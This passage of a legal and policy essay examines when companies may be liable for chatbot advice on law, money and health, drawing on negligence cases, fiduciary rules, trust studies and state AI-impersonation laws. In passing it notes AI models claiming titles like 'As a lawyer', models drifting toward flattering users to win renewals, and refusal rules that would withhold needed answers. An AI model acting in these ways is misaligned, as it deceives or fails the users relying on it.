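Lord Reid, one of the judges, said that someone who realizes that another person is trusting their judgment has three choices. They can decline to answer, answer but make clear that they accept no responsibility or haven't looked into the matter carefully, or simply answer and take on a duty of care. A chatbot can likewise refuse, answer with a disclaimer or answer outright. On Lord Reid's account, a clear disclaimer protects the speaker as well as refusing does, although it may not protect the listener.

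English courts first based this liability on reasonable reliance and later restated it as an "assumption of responsibility" by the speaker, according to Oxford University Press's law student guide, *Chapter 4 Outline answers to essay questions*. Nolan (2019), in *Assumption of Responsibility*, defends the newer phrase as "perfectly meaningful" against some critics who dismiss it as empty.

People may reasonably rely on a chatbot even when its maker has said it accepts no responsibility. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) calls this "advisory intimacy without a subject", meaning that users feel they are consulting a counsellor although nobody has agreed to answer for the advice. The essay presents no new data, and it makes the legal problem look harder than it is. A court can consider what the company offering the chatbot promised and what it should have expected users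 to do, without having to find a mind behind the answer.

American courts often follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of case law. It covers people who carelessly supply false information in the course of their business or in another transaction in which they have a financial interest. They are liable for the financial loss of someone who justifiably relied on the information, but only if that person belonged to the limited group it was meant for and used it in the kind of transaction the speaker had in mind.

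Section 552 fits Ben's and Cara's cases poorly. It concerns information for the guidance of others "in their business transactions", and a tenant defending a home is not obviously doing business. It also covers only financial loss, so if Cara fainted after following a wrong answer, she would have to rely on Section 311 of the same Restatement, which covers physical harm caused by careless information.

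### One unpaid consultation

In August 1971 John Togstad's doctors placed a clamp on an artery in his neck to treat an aneurysm. He lost his speech and most of the use of his right arm and leg. About 14 months later his wife, Joan, told the lawyer Jerre Miller what had happened at the hospital. They talked for 45 minutes to an hour without discussing a fee, and Miller never sent a bill. By her account, he said he did not think they had a case but would talk to his partner. She heard nothing more, concluded there was no case, and did not see another lawyer for a year. By then the two-year deadline for suing had passed.

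In *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), the Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld a verdict of $649,500 against a lawyer, Miller, and his firm. Under one theory, a lawyer-client relationship arises whenever someone seeks and receives legal advice in circumstances in which a reasonable person would rely on it. Under the other, a contract theory, the lawyer must have given the advice at the person's request, and because Joan Togstad had paid nothing, her reliance had to take the place of payment. The court did not choose between them because the evidence satisfied both.

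The ethics lawyer Anthony Davis told Bloomberg Government that a malpractice claim requires some kind of contract. AI companies can take less comfort from that after the ruling, because in Minnesota advice and foreseeable reliance can be enough, at least when the adviser is a lawyer.

Miller's two mistakes were giving an opinion without the necessary research and failing to mention the deadline for suing. The Togstads' expert said that the research should have included at least getting the hospital records and consulting a medical specialist. A lawyer who testified for Miller said that someone who just turns down a case needs only to say so. A flat refusal might therefore have protected Miller. It might also have sent Joan Togstad to another lawyer sooner, but it would not have told her that she had about 11 months left to sue.

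Minnesota's highest court later applied similar reasoning to medicine in *Warren v. Dinter* (2019). A nurse practitioner had phoned a hospital doctor about admitting a patient. The doctor did not admit the patient, who died within days. He had never met or treated her, but the court let her family's claim go ahead because he could have foreseen that the nurse would rely on his decision. Critics consider the ruling too broad.

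### The readers of a mushroom guide

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts picked and ate wild mushrooms after checking them against *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued G.P. Putnam's Sons, alleging that the book gave misleading descriptions of the deadliest species. Putnam had bought copies from a British publisher and sold them in the United States, but had neither written nor edited the text.

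In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the publisher. Product-liability law can make a seller pay without proof of carelessness, but the judges held that it covers physical things, not the ideas in a book. The negligence claim also failed, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes.

A publisher can take on that duty. The opinion's example was an earlier case in which *Good Housekeeping* had examined a product and given it a guarantee seal. Putnam had done nothing similar, although its flyleaf told readers they could identify mushrooms "at a glance". In *Sinai v. Mitchell Books*, the Ninth Circuit later restated the rule with an exception for publishers that give an express warranty.

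The mushroom hunters relied on the book as completely as Joan Togstad relied on Miller, and their reliance was just as foreseeable, since people buy such a guide to learn which mushrooms are safe. Foreseeable reliance is therefore not enough to make a publisher liable. The judges feared that liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. Other courts have reached the same result in medicine and finance. The Pennsylvania Superior Court ruled for the publisher of *The Last Chance Diet* after Patricia Smith's family blamed the book's liquid-protein diet for her death. An Ohio court ruled for the *Wall Street Journal* in a case over an inaccurate description of some bonds.

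Courts have, by contrast, treated aeronautical charts as products. The Ninth Circuit compared them to a compass, a technical tool that people follow directly, and compared the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be treated like the charts.

A chatbot resembles the book when it explains how courts count days, but it is closer to the chart when it reads the date on Ben's summons and tells him that his reply is due on Friday. The remark about software in *Winter* did not affect the outcome, so it gives courts only a possible argument.

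### A known person, a known purpose and an acceptance of responsibility

| | *Hedley Byrne* | *Togstad* | *Winter* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the speaker know who would rely on the answer? | It knew that a customer of another bank was asking | Yes, she was in Miller's office | No, anyone could buy the book |
| Did the speaker know what the answer was for? | Yes, deciding whether to trust a particular company | Yes, deciding whether to sue | Only in general |
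| Did the speaker accept responsibility? | No, it expressly declined | The jury could find that Miller did | No |
| Was the speaker liable? | No | Yes | No |

A general chatbot's answer to Ben falls between *Togstad* and *Winter*. His summons shows what he needs to decide and by when, so in one sense the speaker knows the person and the purpose. But no employee of the chatbot's company has read the summons, and a court would have to decide whether a company knows what users tell its software. The company does know in general that tenants ask about eviction, much as Putnam knew that its readers ate mushrooms.

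Products differ most in whether their providers accept responsibility. A general assistant's terms usually disclaim it. A website that promises to tell tenants whether to fight their eviction invites them to bring their facts and trust the result, which puts it closer to Miller. Its terms might also disclaim responsibility, but a judge would have to read them alongside the promise.

### When a disclaimer protects the speaker

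The circumstances in *Hedley Byrne* favoured the disclaimer. Heller attached it to the reference, and the parties were businesses. *Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller* points out that the inquirer had also asked for the reference on the basis that Heller would bear no responsibility. Lord Morris, another of the judges, reasoned that people cannot accept a reply that comes with a condition and then reject the condition.

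A chatbot user who clicked past some terms months ago has agreed to much less. LegalZoom tries to get clearer agreement. Bloomberg Government reports that, in the first line of LegalZoom's terms, customers accept that the company is not a law firm and that its forms do not replace a lawyer's advice.

One dispute in *Togstad* was whether Miller had given a disclaimer. He testified that he had called his view only an opinion, encouraged Joan Togstad to ask another lawyer promptly, and told her that his firm was not expert in medical malpractice. She denied that he had urged her to see another lawyer or mentioned his firm's lack of expertise. The appeal judges had to assume that her account was true, and they treated the missing warnings as a reason to find that a relationship existed. The warnings Miller described would have helped her as well as him by telling her what was uncertain and that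 she needed to hurry.

A speaker's conduct can override a disclaimer, as the bank's phone calls did in the *Westpac* case. That decision interpreted an Australian statute, not the law of negligence, but a similar argument can be made about reliance. If a chatbot says "this is not legal advice" and then tells Ben that he will win, it encourages him to trust it despite the disclaimer.

Some disclaimers fail because they are unfair. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and failed to notice that a chimney lacked proper support. The buyer had paid for the valuation and relied on it, and the chimney later collapsed. The House of Lords held that the valuation's disclaimer, though clear, was unreasonable and had no effect. Lord Griffiths considered the parties' bargaining power, whether the buyer could realistically have paid for separate advice,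 how difficult the surveyor's task was, and which side could better bear or insure against the loss.

Those considerations conflict in the case of a chatbot. Ben cannot negotiate its terms and may be unable to afford a lawyer, while the company can insure itself. But judging an eviction defence from one uploaded document is harder than noticing an unsupported chimney, and Ben may have paid nothing. In Britain, however, a business can never use a disclaimer to escape liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence, so a notice would not defeat a claim by Cara there if the company owed her a duty of care.

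The readers in *Winter* argued that Putnam should at least have warned them that the book was incomplete. The judges replied that Putnam could not know which warnings were needed without checking the whole text, which it had no duty to do. That objection is weaker for a chatbot, which can write a warning for each answer. If it writes "I don't know whether your court counts weekends," Ben knows what to check, which he would not know from a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes."

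### Whether people trust and act on AI advice

A disclaimer that defeats a lawsuit may do nothing to change what people do.

For *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 288 people in total to see how the public responds to legal advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers. They wrote 18 short cases about traffic, planning and property law, based on questions people had asked online. In the first experiment, 100 people living in Britain each read nine answers from ChatGPT and nine from lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each one. Half of the participants knew whether ChatGPT or a lawyer had written each answer.

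| | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Source hidden, repeated (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When people did not know the source, they were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice, and a repeat experiment found the same. When they knew the source, there was no significant difference. Telling people that the advice came from an AI model did not make them reluctant to follow it. In the third experiment, 110 people told the two kinds of answer apart at a rate better than chance, so the preference for ChatGPT does not simply reflect an inability to recognize its style.

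In one case a neighbour objected to the colour of a fence and the council insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT recommended complying. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that its colour and material matter only in special cases, such as in a conservation area. Someone who acted on ChatGPT's answer might have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

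The preference for ChatGPT was small, about half a point or less on a nine-point scale. Three of its answers also opened with phrases such as "As a lawyer", which may have raised the ratings when the source was hidden. The researchers removed these phrases only for the third experiment.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested trust in wrong or doubtful answers. They took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, a much older model, answer them too. Four doctors rated the accuracy of its answers as high for 56% and low for 44%. The researchers recruited 300 people for three experiments. In one, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing their source, imagining that they were the patient.

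| Answer | Rated valid | Trust (1–5) | Would follow it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

People were about as willing to follow an AI answer that doctors doubted as one from a doctor, with no statistically significant differences. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may have been acceptable, since the category included answers that most of the doctors had marked as "maybe" accurate. Current models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but that does not make it easier to spot the mistakes that remain.

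In another of these experiments, 100 people saw answers labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels generally had little effect. The main exception was that people trusted accurate AI answers more when they were labeled as a doctor's.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) examined disclaimers directly. Across 378 responses to passages of advice, people on average rated their trust at 3.94 out of 5 and the likelihood that the information was correct at 4.04. They rated the disclaimers' influence on them at 3.25 on average, with wide variation. People therefore trusted the advice, though they said the disclaimers affected them somewhat. These averages do not show how much trust would have differed without any disclaimer.

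All three studies recorded what people said about advice on somebody else's problem. A tenant facing their own eviction might check the advice more carefully, or might be desperate enough to check it less. Even so, the results give a company little reason to assume that a label or standard notice will stop people from acting on a bad answer.

### Whether reliance should trigger a refusal

A company could tell its model to refuse whenever a user was likely to act on the answer, but the model would seldom have enough information to apply that rule. The same question about a three-day notice could come from a tenant with a hearing tomorrow, a worried sister or a law student. Miller could at least have asked Joan Togstad what she planned to do and phoned her a week later. A chatbot can ask about a user's plans, but users often close the window without reporting what happened.

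A rule based on reliance would also block the best answers first. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 tenants. The better one is right 90% of the time and 90 tenants follow it, so 81 follow a right answer and 9 a wrong one. The worse one is right 60% of the time and 50 tenants follow it, so 30 follow a right answer and 20 a wrong one. The rule would block the better chatbot, although that chatbot misleads fewer tenants and helps far more.

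The *Togstad* test has the same feature, because relying on a chatbot becomes more reasonable as its answers improve. This makes sense in a malpractice case, where the result is a duty to take care, but much less sense as a reason to withhold the answer. Trust is also not a reliable sign that an answer is good, as the ratings of GPT-3's doubtful answers show.

A defender of the rule could limit it to cases where reliance is visible. Ben might write that his reply is due tomorrow. Ana might say that she is signing the transfer form this afternoon. Cara might say that her doctor told her to keep taking the drug but she has decided to stop. In each case, the message is good evidence that the user is about to act, and the step may be hard to reverse.

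These signs justify more care, but a refusal could also do the most damage in these cases. Ben has no time to find another source, so he needs to know how to file a reply and which office to phone in the morning. If the model cannot tell whether weekends count, it should decline to calculate the date and say why. Ana needs to hear about the early-withdrawal penalty before she signs. Cara needs to know that stopping some blood-pressure drugs suddenly can be dangerous, and that she should call her doctor or a pharmacist first.

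Rejection of a professional opinion is the hardest sign to interpret. Cara may be wrong to overrule her doctor, but Joan Togstad would have been right to doubt Miller. A chatbot that refused to discuss her case because a lawyer had already given an opinion would have repeated Miller's mistake. A better answer would have told her that deadlines for such claims can be as short as two years and that she should see a specialist straight away.

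The absence of these signs proves little, because many people with a deadline don't mention it. A model can ask "Is there a date on the summons?" before it answers, but if people learn that mentioning a deadline gets them a refusal, they will hide it, and the model will answer without knowing how little time they have.

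## Compensation and regularity

The compensation and regularity tests depend on facts about the adviser rather than the client. A chatbot's maker seldom knows whether Ben will act on an answer, but it knows how it earns money and how often its model answers questions about eviction.

Payment matters because an adviser who earns money from a client's decision may have a conflict of interest, and because an adviser who accepts a fee has taken on a job instead of just offering an opinion. Regularity distinguishes giving advice as a business from a friend's occasional remark. If Ana's neighbour once tells her to leave her savings where they are, requiring the neighbour to register as an investment adviser would do little to protect her.

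### What counts as compensation

Some financial professionals earn a larger commission if a client picks one product over another, while others earn the same whatever the client picks. In *The Department of Labor's 2024 Final Rule on Investment Advice*, a report for the US Congress, Myers and Topoleski (2024) trace the conflict of interest to variable pay and suggest that equal pay across products could reduce it.

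SEC staff interpreted the Investment Advisers Act in a 1987 release, *Applicability of the Investment Advisers Act to Financial Planners, Pension Consultants* (Release IA-1092), which treats any economic benefit as compensation. An adviser doesn't have to charge separately for advice, because a single fee for several services counts, and so does a commission on whatever the client buys.

The SEC went further in 2011, stating that anyone who receives compensation from one client is an adviser to all their clients, including those who pay nothing. A court case has since put that view in doubt. Evarist Amah raised money from members of his religion and told them their investments were doing far better than they were. The trial judge found no proof that Amah had received or expected pay from these investors, but relied on the SEC's statement to hold that he was an investment adviser because he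 expected pay from other clients.

In *U.S. Sec. & Exch. Comm'n v. Amah* (2026), three Second Circuit judges set aside that part of the judgment. The SEC had offered only its own earlier interpretation, but under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means and may not simply defer to an agency. The judges called the definition's meaning a "novel and important issue" and sent it back to the trial court, noting that a fresh look might lead to the same result. Their order is not binding precedent, and it left Amah liable for fraud under other securities laws. The SEC's view may still carry some weight if it is persuasive, according to the National Law Review's *Second Circuit Applies Loper Bright to Reject Reliance on SEC Definition* (2026).

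The case leaves open whether expected pay is enough, and whether one paying client makes someone an adviser to the rest. Both questions matter for chatbots because many have both free and paying users. If the SEC's reading stands, Ana could be an advisory client without paying anything.

### Free use, subscriptions, advertising and commissions

Suppose a chatbot tells Ana to move her $180,000 to an individual account. Its maker could earn money in several ways:

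| Source of income | Is it compensation under the SEC's reading? | Does the company earn more if Ana moves her money? |
|---|---|---|
| None from Ana, who uses a free version | Arguable, especially if other users pay | No |
| A $20 monthly subscription | Yes, as a single fee for many services | No |
| Advertisements beside the answer | Probably, since her question brings in revenue | Possibly, if advertisers pay only when she opens an account |
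| A 1% commission from the new account's provider | Yes | Yes, by $1,800 |

The subscription and the commission both count as compensation, but only the commission gives the company a direct stake in Ana's decision. A subscription can still distort answers, though less obviously, because the company wants Ana to renew and she may be more likely to do so if the chatbot agrees with her. If she is already keen to move her savings, a model trained on renewals could end up encouraging her.

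Advertising could work like either. A bank that pays a fixed price for a banner has bought Ana's attention, and the banner need not change the answer below which it appears. If the bank pays to have its account mentioned first, or to have its fees left out, the payment changes the advice. Such a payment would also weaken any claim to the publisher's exclusion, because the Supreme Court in *Lowe* understood a genuine publication to be disinterested.

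Laws on legal and medical practice often cover unpaid help too, as Nebraska's definition of law practice and California's definition of diagnosis do. These laws exist mainly to protect people from incompetence, and a wrong diagnosis does as much harm when it is free. Dropping its fees would therefore strengthen a company's argument under the Advisers Act, but not under Nebraska's law if its chatbot advised Ben, or under California's if it diagnosed Cara.

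### When advice becomes a business

Under the 1987 release, advising need not be someone's main business. SEC staff consider a person to be in the business of advising if any one of these is true:

- The person claims to be an investment adviser or to provide investment advice.
- The person receives a clearly definable charge for the advice, or a payment that depends on the client following it.
- The person gives specific investment advice on anything other than "rare, isolated and non-periodic instances".

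A general assistant could avoid the first two if its marketing never mentioned investing and its maker charged one price for everything from recipes to computer code. The last is harder to avoid because the SEC counts advice given to all clients together, and a popular chatbot answers questions like Ana's all day, even if she asks only one.

The SEC's definition of "specific" advice includes advice about categories such as mutual funds or medical technology stocks, as well as a recommendation to put certain percentages of a client's assets into such categories. It excludes a general recommendation to divide savings among securities, life insurance and tangible assets. A chatbot could therefore tell Ana to spread her savings without giving specific advice, but telling her to put 60% in stock funds would be specific. This distinction depends on the content of the answer, not on how often the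 chatbot gives it.

### The five-part test for pension advice

The US Labor Department's 1975 test for retirement-plan advice counts regularity differently. The current text appears in eCFR's *Definition of "Fiduciary"*. Advisers who do not control the plan's money are fiduciaries only if they receive a fee or other compensation, directly or indirectly, and meet all five parts of the test. The table applies these parts to a chatbot that, in a single conversation, tells Ana to move her savings.

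| Part of the test | Ana's conversation |
|---|---|
| The adviser values securities or other property, or makes a recommendation about buying, selling or investing in them | Probably met, since moving the money usually means selling the plan's funds |
| The adviser does this on a regular basis | Not met |
| The adviser and the client have a mutual agreement, arrangement or understanding about the advice | Doubtful, especially if the company's terms tell users not to treat answers as advice |
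| They understand that the advice will be a primary basis for investment decisions | Doubtful for the same reason, even if Ana relies on nothing else |
| They understand that the advice will be individualized to the client's particular needs | Arguable, if the chatbot uses her age and withdrawal plans |

Even the first part is open to argument. In a 2005 letter, the Labor Department said that advice to move money out of a plan was generally not investment advice under this test. It withdrew the letter in a 2020 document that it has now also withdrawn. The letter's status therefore needs clarifying, according to Groom Law Group's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test* (2026).

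The mutual understanding does not have to be in writing, so a company's terms might not settle the matter. A court could also consider how the company presented the chatbot and what the chatbot told Ana. But the regularity requirement alone defeats her claim, even if the understanding was clear.

If Ana had instead asked the chatbot about her plan's funds every month for two years, the same recommendation would probably meet the regularity requirement, so her protection would depend on how many questions she had asked before.

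The requirement made more sense in 1975. Professional managers ran most pension plans then, and the workplace accounts common today, in which workers choose their own investments, did not exist. An adviser to those managers could expect to advise them repeatedly. Workers now make many investment decisions themselves, and they may decide only once whether to move a lifetime's savings. The Department of Labor (2024) argued that one-time advice is often the most important that a retirement investor will ever receive.

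### The attempts to replace it

The Labor Department has tried since 2010 to bring such advice within the law. It withdrew its first proposal in 2011 after strong opposition. A rule issued in 2016 dropped the "regular basis" and "primary basis" requirements, so a paid recommendation directed to a particular person about their investments could be enough to make the person giving it a fiduciary.

The Fifth Circuit struck down the 2016 rule in *Chamber of Commerce of the U.S. v. U.S. Dep't of Labor* (2018). Judge Edith Jones wrote that the 1975 test captured the essence of a fiduciary relationship, a special relationship of trust and confidence. The new rule would have covered almost every stockbroker and insurance agent who dealt with retirement savers. Jones wrote that it had already led companies including MetLife, AIG and Merrill Lynch to leave parts of the market, and that people with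 small accounts who preferred to pay commissions might lose all advice because they could not afford management fees.

In 2020 the Labor Department tried to reinterpret the old test instead of replacing it. It still accepted that an isolated recommendation was not regular, but argued that a recommendation to move savings could start a regular relationship if the adviser expected to keep advising on the new account. On that view, a financial planner who moved Ana's money and then managed it for ten years would have been a fiduciary from the first conversation.

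One brokerage firm, Baird, responded by forbidding its advisers to recommend that investors move savings out of an employer's plan, because complying with the Labor Department's conditions would have been expensive and time-consuming. Its general counsel's statement appears in *American Securities Association v United States Department of Labor* (2023), a Florida case in which the judge rejected the reinterpretation. A Texas judge did the same in 2025. An AI company might likewise stop its model from giving a certain kind of answer if heavy duties applied only to answers of that kind.

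The 2024 rule kept a regularity requirement but applied it to the adviser's business instead of to each client. To qualify as a fiduciary, an adviser had to make professional investment recommendations regularly as part of their business, but did not have to advise the same client more than once. The circumstances also had to suggest to a reasonable investor that the recommendation rested on expert judgment about their needs and served their best interest. An adviser who expressly claimed to be a fiduciary could qualify without meeting these conditions.

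If a specialized retirement chatbot had recommended that Ana make a transfer, it might well have met this definition. The maker of a general assistant would have had a better defence, since it could argue that nobody would reasonably take the assistant for a professional looking after Ana's interests.

The 2024 rule never took effect. Two Texas judges suspended it in July 2024, and their final rulings in March 2026 left the 1975 test in force. The US Department of Labor does not currently plan to write another rule. Its assistant secretary said the 2024 rule wrongly covered brokers and insurance agents who had no relationship of trust with their customers.

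Ana may have no relationship of trust with a salesperson who offers her an account once, and a fiduciary's duties may be too heavy for that encounter. But that single recommendation can still cost her thousands of dollars. The 1975 test identifies relationships that deserve special loyalty, but it does not measure how much a person could lose from one answer.

### Advice "solely incidental" to other work

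The Advisers Act excludes lawyers, accountants, engineers and teachers whose investment advice is "solely incidental" to their profession. An accountant preparing Ana's tax return would not become an investment adviser by mentioning that selling a fund this year would raise her tax bill.

Like the accountant, a general-purpose chatbot handles investment questions as a small part of what it does. But the exclusion for professionals applies only to the four named professions. According to the SEC, anyone else who meets the definition of an adviser is covered even if the advice is incidental to their work.

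The comparison is also weaker than it looks. The accountant's remark arises from the tax return, and the accountant has seen the relevant documents. When Ana asks a chatbot whether to move her savings, advice is the only service she wants at that moment, even if she asked for a soup recipe an hour earlier. Even if such advice is a small share of a company's total business, it can also amount to a very large number of answers.

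A lawyer or accountant who claims to offer financial planning loses the exclusion. The SEC also looks at everything a person does for clients. A planner who gives only general advice under that title, but recommends particular securities while acting as a broker's representative, cannot claim to be outside the advice business. If the law ever extended the exclusion to general assistants, the same limits would be useful. A company could not advertise its chatbot as a retirement planner and call the advice incidental. It also could not claim to be outside the advice business by keeping the chatbot's answers general while a linked trading service recommended a particular fund to Ana.

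### Why neither test can decide when to refuse

Suppose a company told its model to refuse whenever the company received compensation and gave answers regularly. A subscription chatbot would meet both conditions for every question, so it would refuse to advise a user on whether to put all her savings into a bond, explain what a bond is, or give her the court's address.

Applying the compensation test to each user separately would not give sensible results. Free users would get answers that subscribers could not, even though the model and the risk of error are the same. A company could also avoid the rule by giving away the chatbot and earning its money from advertisers, which might make the advice worse.

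Counting how often each person asks would be no better. Ana could get a recommendation in her first conversation, when the chatbot had little information about her, and a refusal in her tenth, when it had details of her debts and withdrawal plans. She could also reset the count by opening a new account. A rule that allowed only regular users to get advice would exclude someone facing eviction for the first time.

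The case for using payment as a boundary is strongest for commissions, because they are tied to particular answers. If a company earned $1,800 when Ana moved her savings, it could tell its model not to recommend the move. That would be safer than a biased recommendation, but it would deprive Ana of the advice. If the company gave up the commission instead, she could have the recommendation without the bias.

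### Rules for the company instead of the model

Retirement law already regulates how fiduciaries are paid. It generally bans pay that varies with the advice and pay from third parties, but the Labor Department allows both under conditions reprinted in its *Retirement Security Rule* (2026). The adviser must act in the client's best interest, charge no more than is reasonable and avoid misleading statements. The firm must describe its material conflicts of interest in writing and, before any transfer it recommends, explain why it recommends it. It must also review its own compliance afterwards.

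This permission does not cover advice that website software generates from the investor's personal information without a human adviser. The 2024 changes would have extended it to such services, but the courts struck those changes down too. A fully automated service that counted as a fiduciary would therefore need another exemption to accept a commission. But a chatbot that gave Ana one recommendation would not make its maker a fiduciary under the 1975 test, so this part of the law would not stop the maker from collecting the $1,800.

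An AI company could close that gap voluntarily by refusing any payment that depends on what its model recommends about money, law or medicine. The same rule would protect Ben from a chatbot that steered him to a law firm because the firm paid for clients, and Cara from one that favoured a drug maker's product. The company would lose some income, but its model could still answer every question.

Disclosure is a weaker alternative. Ana would learn far more from "We earn $1,800 if you open this account" than from a general notice that the service contains advertising, and she might look more carefully at the fees. But she would still have to work out how the payment affected the answer, which may be impossible if the model left out a better option. Disclosure works better for a fixed-price advertisement that is clearly separate from the answer and has no influence on it.

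The company would also need to explain what it had compared. Labor Department guidance on transfers, which survived the Florida case, lists the main points to consider: the option of leaving the money in the old plan, the fees under each option, whether the employer pays some of the plan's costs, and the services and investments each option offers. If a chatbot covered all of these, Ana could see when a recommendation left out the $900 a year in extra fees.

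Outsiders could check for paid influence by asking about the same invented client many times, half the time with a sponsor among the possible providers and half the time with an otherwise identical provider that pays nothing. If the chatbot recommends the sponsor more often, the company has a problem regardless of its policy. A similar test could detect the pressure to please subscribers. The invented clients would all have the same age, fees and withdrawal plans, but half would say they were eager to move their savings and half that they were reluctant. The chatbot should give both groups the same account of the costs.

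## Claiming a licence, and who counts as the practitioner

People can break the law by presenting themselves as qualified professionals, even if they never advise anyone. California prohibits people without a medical licence from using terms or letters that suggest they are physicians, as Nixon Peabody's *Proposed California law seeks to curb AI tools impersonating health care providers* (2025) explains. The same people may still publish a detailed guide to blood-pressure drugs.

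The law has good reasons to be stricter about claiming a false title than about sharing professional knowledge. A false title misleads the patients licensing is meant to protect. It is also easy to prove, since a prosecutor needs only the advertisement, not an expert's opinion on whether some remark was a diagnosis. And banning false titles doesn't keep accurate medical or legal information from the public.

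Professional titles can affect trust in AI answers too, as the doctor's label did in Shekar and colleagues' study. Models sometimes claim a title unprompted, and Schneiders and colleagues collected such "As a lawyer" answers from ChatGPT.

However, a service can be illegal even if the person providing it claims no professional title. Florida stopped Marilyn Brumbaugh from answering her customers' questions about divorce forms, even though none of them thought she was a lawyer.

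### State laws that ban a claim and laws that ban a service

Several states have applied these ideas to AI. Some of their laws ban claiming to be a professional, while others ban doing a professional's work. The difference matters a great deal to someone asking a question.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends the state's existing bans on false health-care titles to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses those titles in its advertising or functionality. It also bans any term, letter or phrase implying that a licensed human is providing the AI's advice. Each use is a separate violation, and the licensing boards can seek court orders to stop violations. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *California's AB 489 Signed into Law* (2025). The Medical Board of California (2025) planned to have a code for tracking complaints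 under the law in place that month.

A chatbot would break AB 489 if it introduced itself to Cara as "Dr Reed, your cardiologist". If it claimed no title and told her to skip a dose, it would not break AB 489, although California's separate ban on unlicensed medical practice might apply. Health Law Advisor's *The AI Doctor Is Out* interprets AB 489 as covering even conversational tone. That seems too broad, because the law covers terms, letters and phrases, not a calm bedside manner. But a phrase such as "In my years of treating patients" could still fall under the law, because it implies a licence without mentioning one.

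Illinois's 2025 law on AI therapy, HB 1806, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions by itself. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation. The law exempts public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, so whether it applies can still depend on how a product describes itself. It is less clear whether the law covers a general assistant when someone confides in it about their anxiety, because the definition of therapy is broad enough to include services that improve a person's mental health.

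Nevada's AB 406, also from 2025, bars AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care and from calling a chatbot a therapist or psychiatrist. It also bars them from offering a system specifically programmed to do what would count as such care if a person did it. The words "specifically programmed" probably leave general assistants outside the second ban, much as OpenAI's November 2026 usage policy separates specialized tools from ChatGPT.

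The law firm Dechert mentions a Tennessee law, SB 1580, alongside these two, and contrasts all three with a New York bill that covers many professions. That bill has changed from a service ban into a claim ban. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263* (2025) originally barred a chatbot's proprietor from letting it provide any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if it came from a person. Users could have sued for their losses. The bill's title referred to "impersonating" professionals, but a proprietor could have broken it even if the chatbot never claimed to be one.

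In March, Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argued that the bill reached far beyond impersonation and left courts to guess where lawful information ends. The objection is sound. Under New York's *Dacey* decision, a general explanation is not legal practice, so the bill should have left such answers alone. But a company facing lawsuits over every doubtful answer might have found it cheaper to stop its chatbot from discussing law and medicine in New York at all.

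The sponsors rewrote the bill in May. The New York State Senate's amended *Senate Bill 7263--A* would forbid operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious practitioner in a way that would be illegal for a person. The amendment removed the private right to sue, and the attorney general would enforce the law with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Telling users they are talking to a chatbot would not protect an operator, but an operator would not be liable if a user deliberately got around its safeguards.

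New York has not passed the bill. It went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263*, while a matching Assembly bill had reached its third reading. In August the Senate bill's main sponsor introduced another version, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10675* (2026), which adds teachers to the list of professions. Neither version covers investment advisers, so neither would protect Ana from a chatbot that falsely called itself one.

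| Measure | What it bans | Who can be liable | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 489 | The claim: health-care titles, and wording that implies a licensed human | Developers and deployers | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois HB 1806 | The service: therapy that no licensed person conducts | Anyone offering therapy, and therapists who misuse AI | In force since August 2025 |
| Nevada AB 406 | Both, for mental health care | AI providers | In force since July 2025 |
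| New York S7263, original text | The service, across many professions | Whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot | Replaced in May 2026 |
| New York S7263-A | The claim, across many professions | The same, if they knowingly permit it | In committee, not passed |

States can also act without a special law. They are likely to do so over companion chatbots, because some services let users create a character that calls itself a psychologist and let other people talk to it. In August 2025 Texas's attorney general opened an investigation into Meta and Character.AI over chatbots that had allegedly posed as mental health professionals. It relied on consumer-protection law, which forbids deceiving customers about a product. The investigation does not establish that either company broke the law. The advantage of this approach is that the state would have to show that the chatbot's claim was false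 and misleading, but would not have to prove that the conversation was therapy.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

A ban on false titles does not apply when a chatbot has not claimed one, so a court has to decide whether anybody practised a profession. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* is among the first cases to raise this question about legal work. Most of what is known about ChatGPT's part in the dispute comes from the insurer's complaint, whose allegations no court has tested.

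Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer. The insurer, Nippon, began paying her in 2019 for problems with her hands and elbows, and stopped in November 2021 after deciding she was no longer disabled under the policy. She sued, and the two sides settled in January 2024. Nippon made a payment, Dela Torre gave up every claim connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning permanently.

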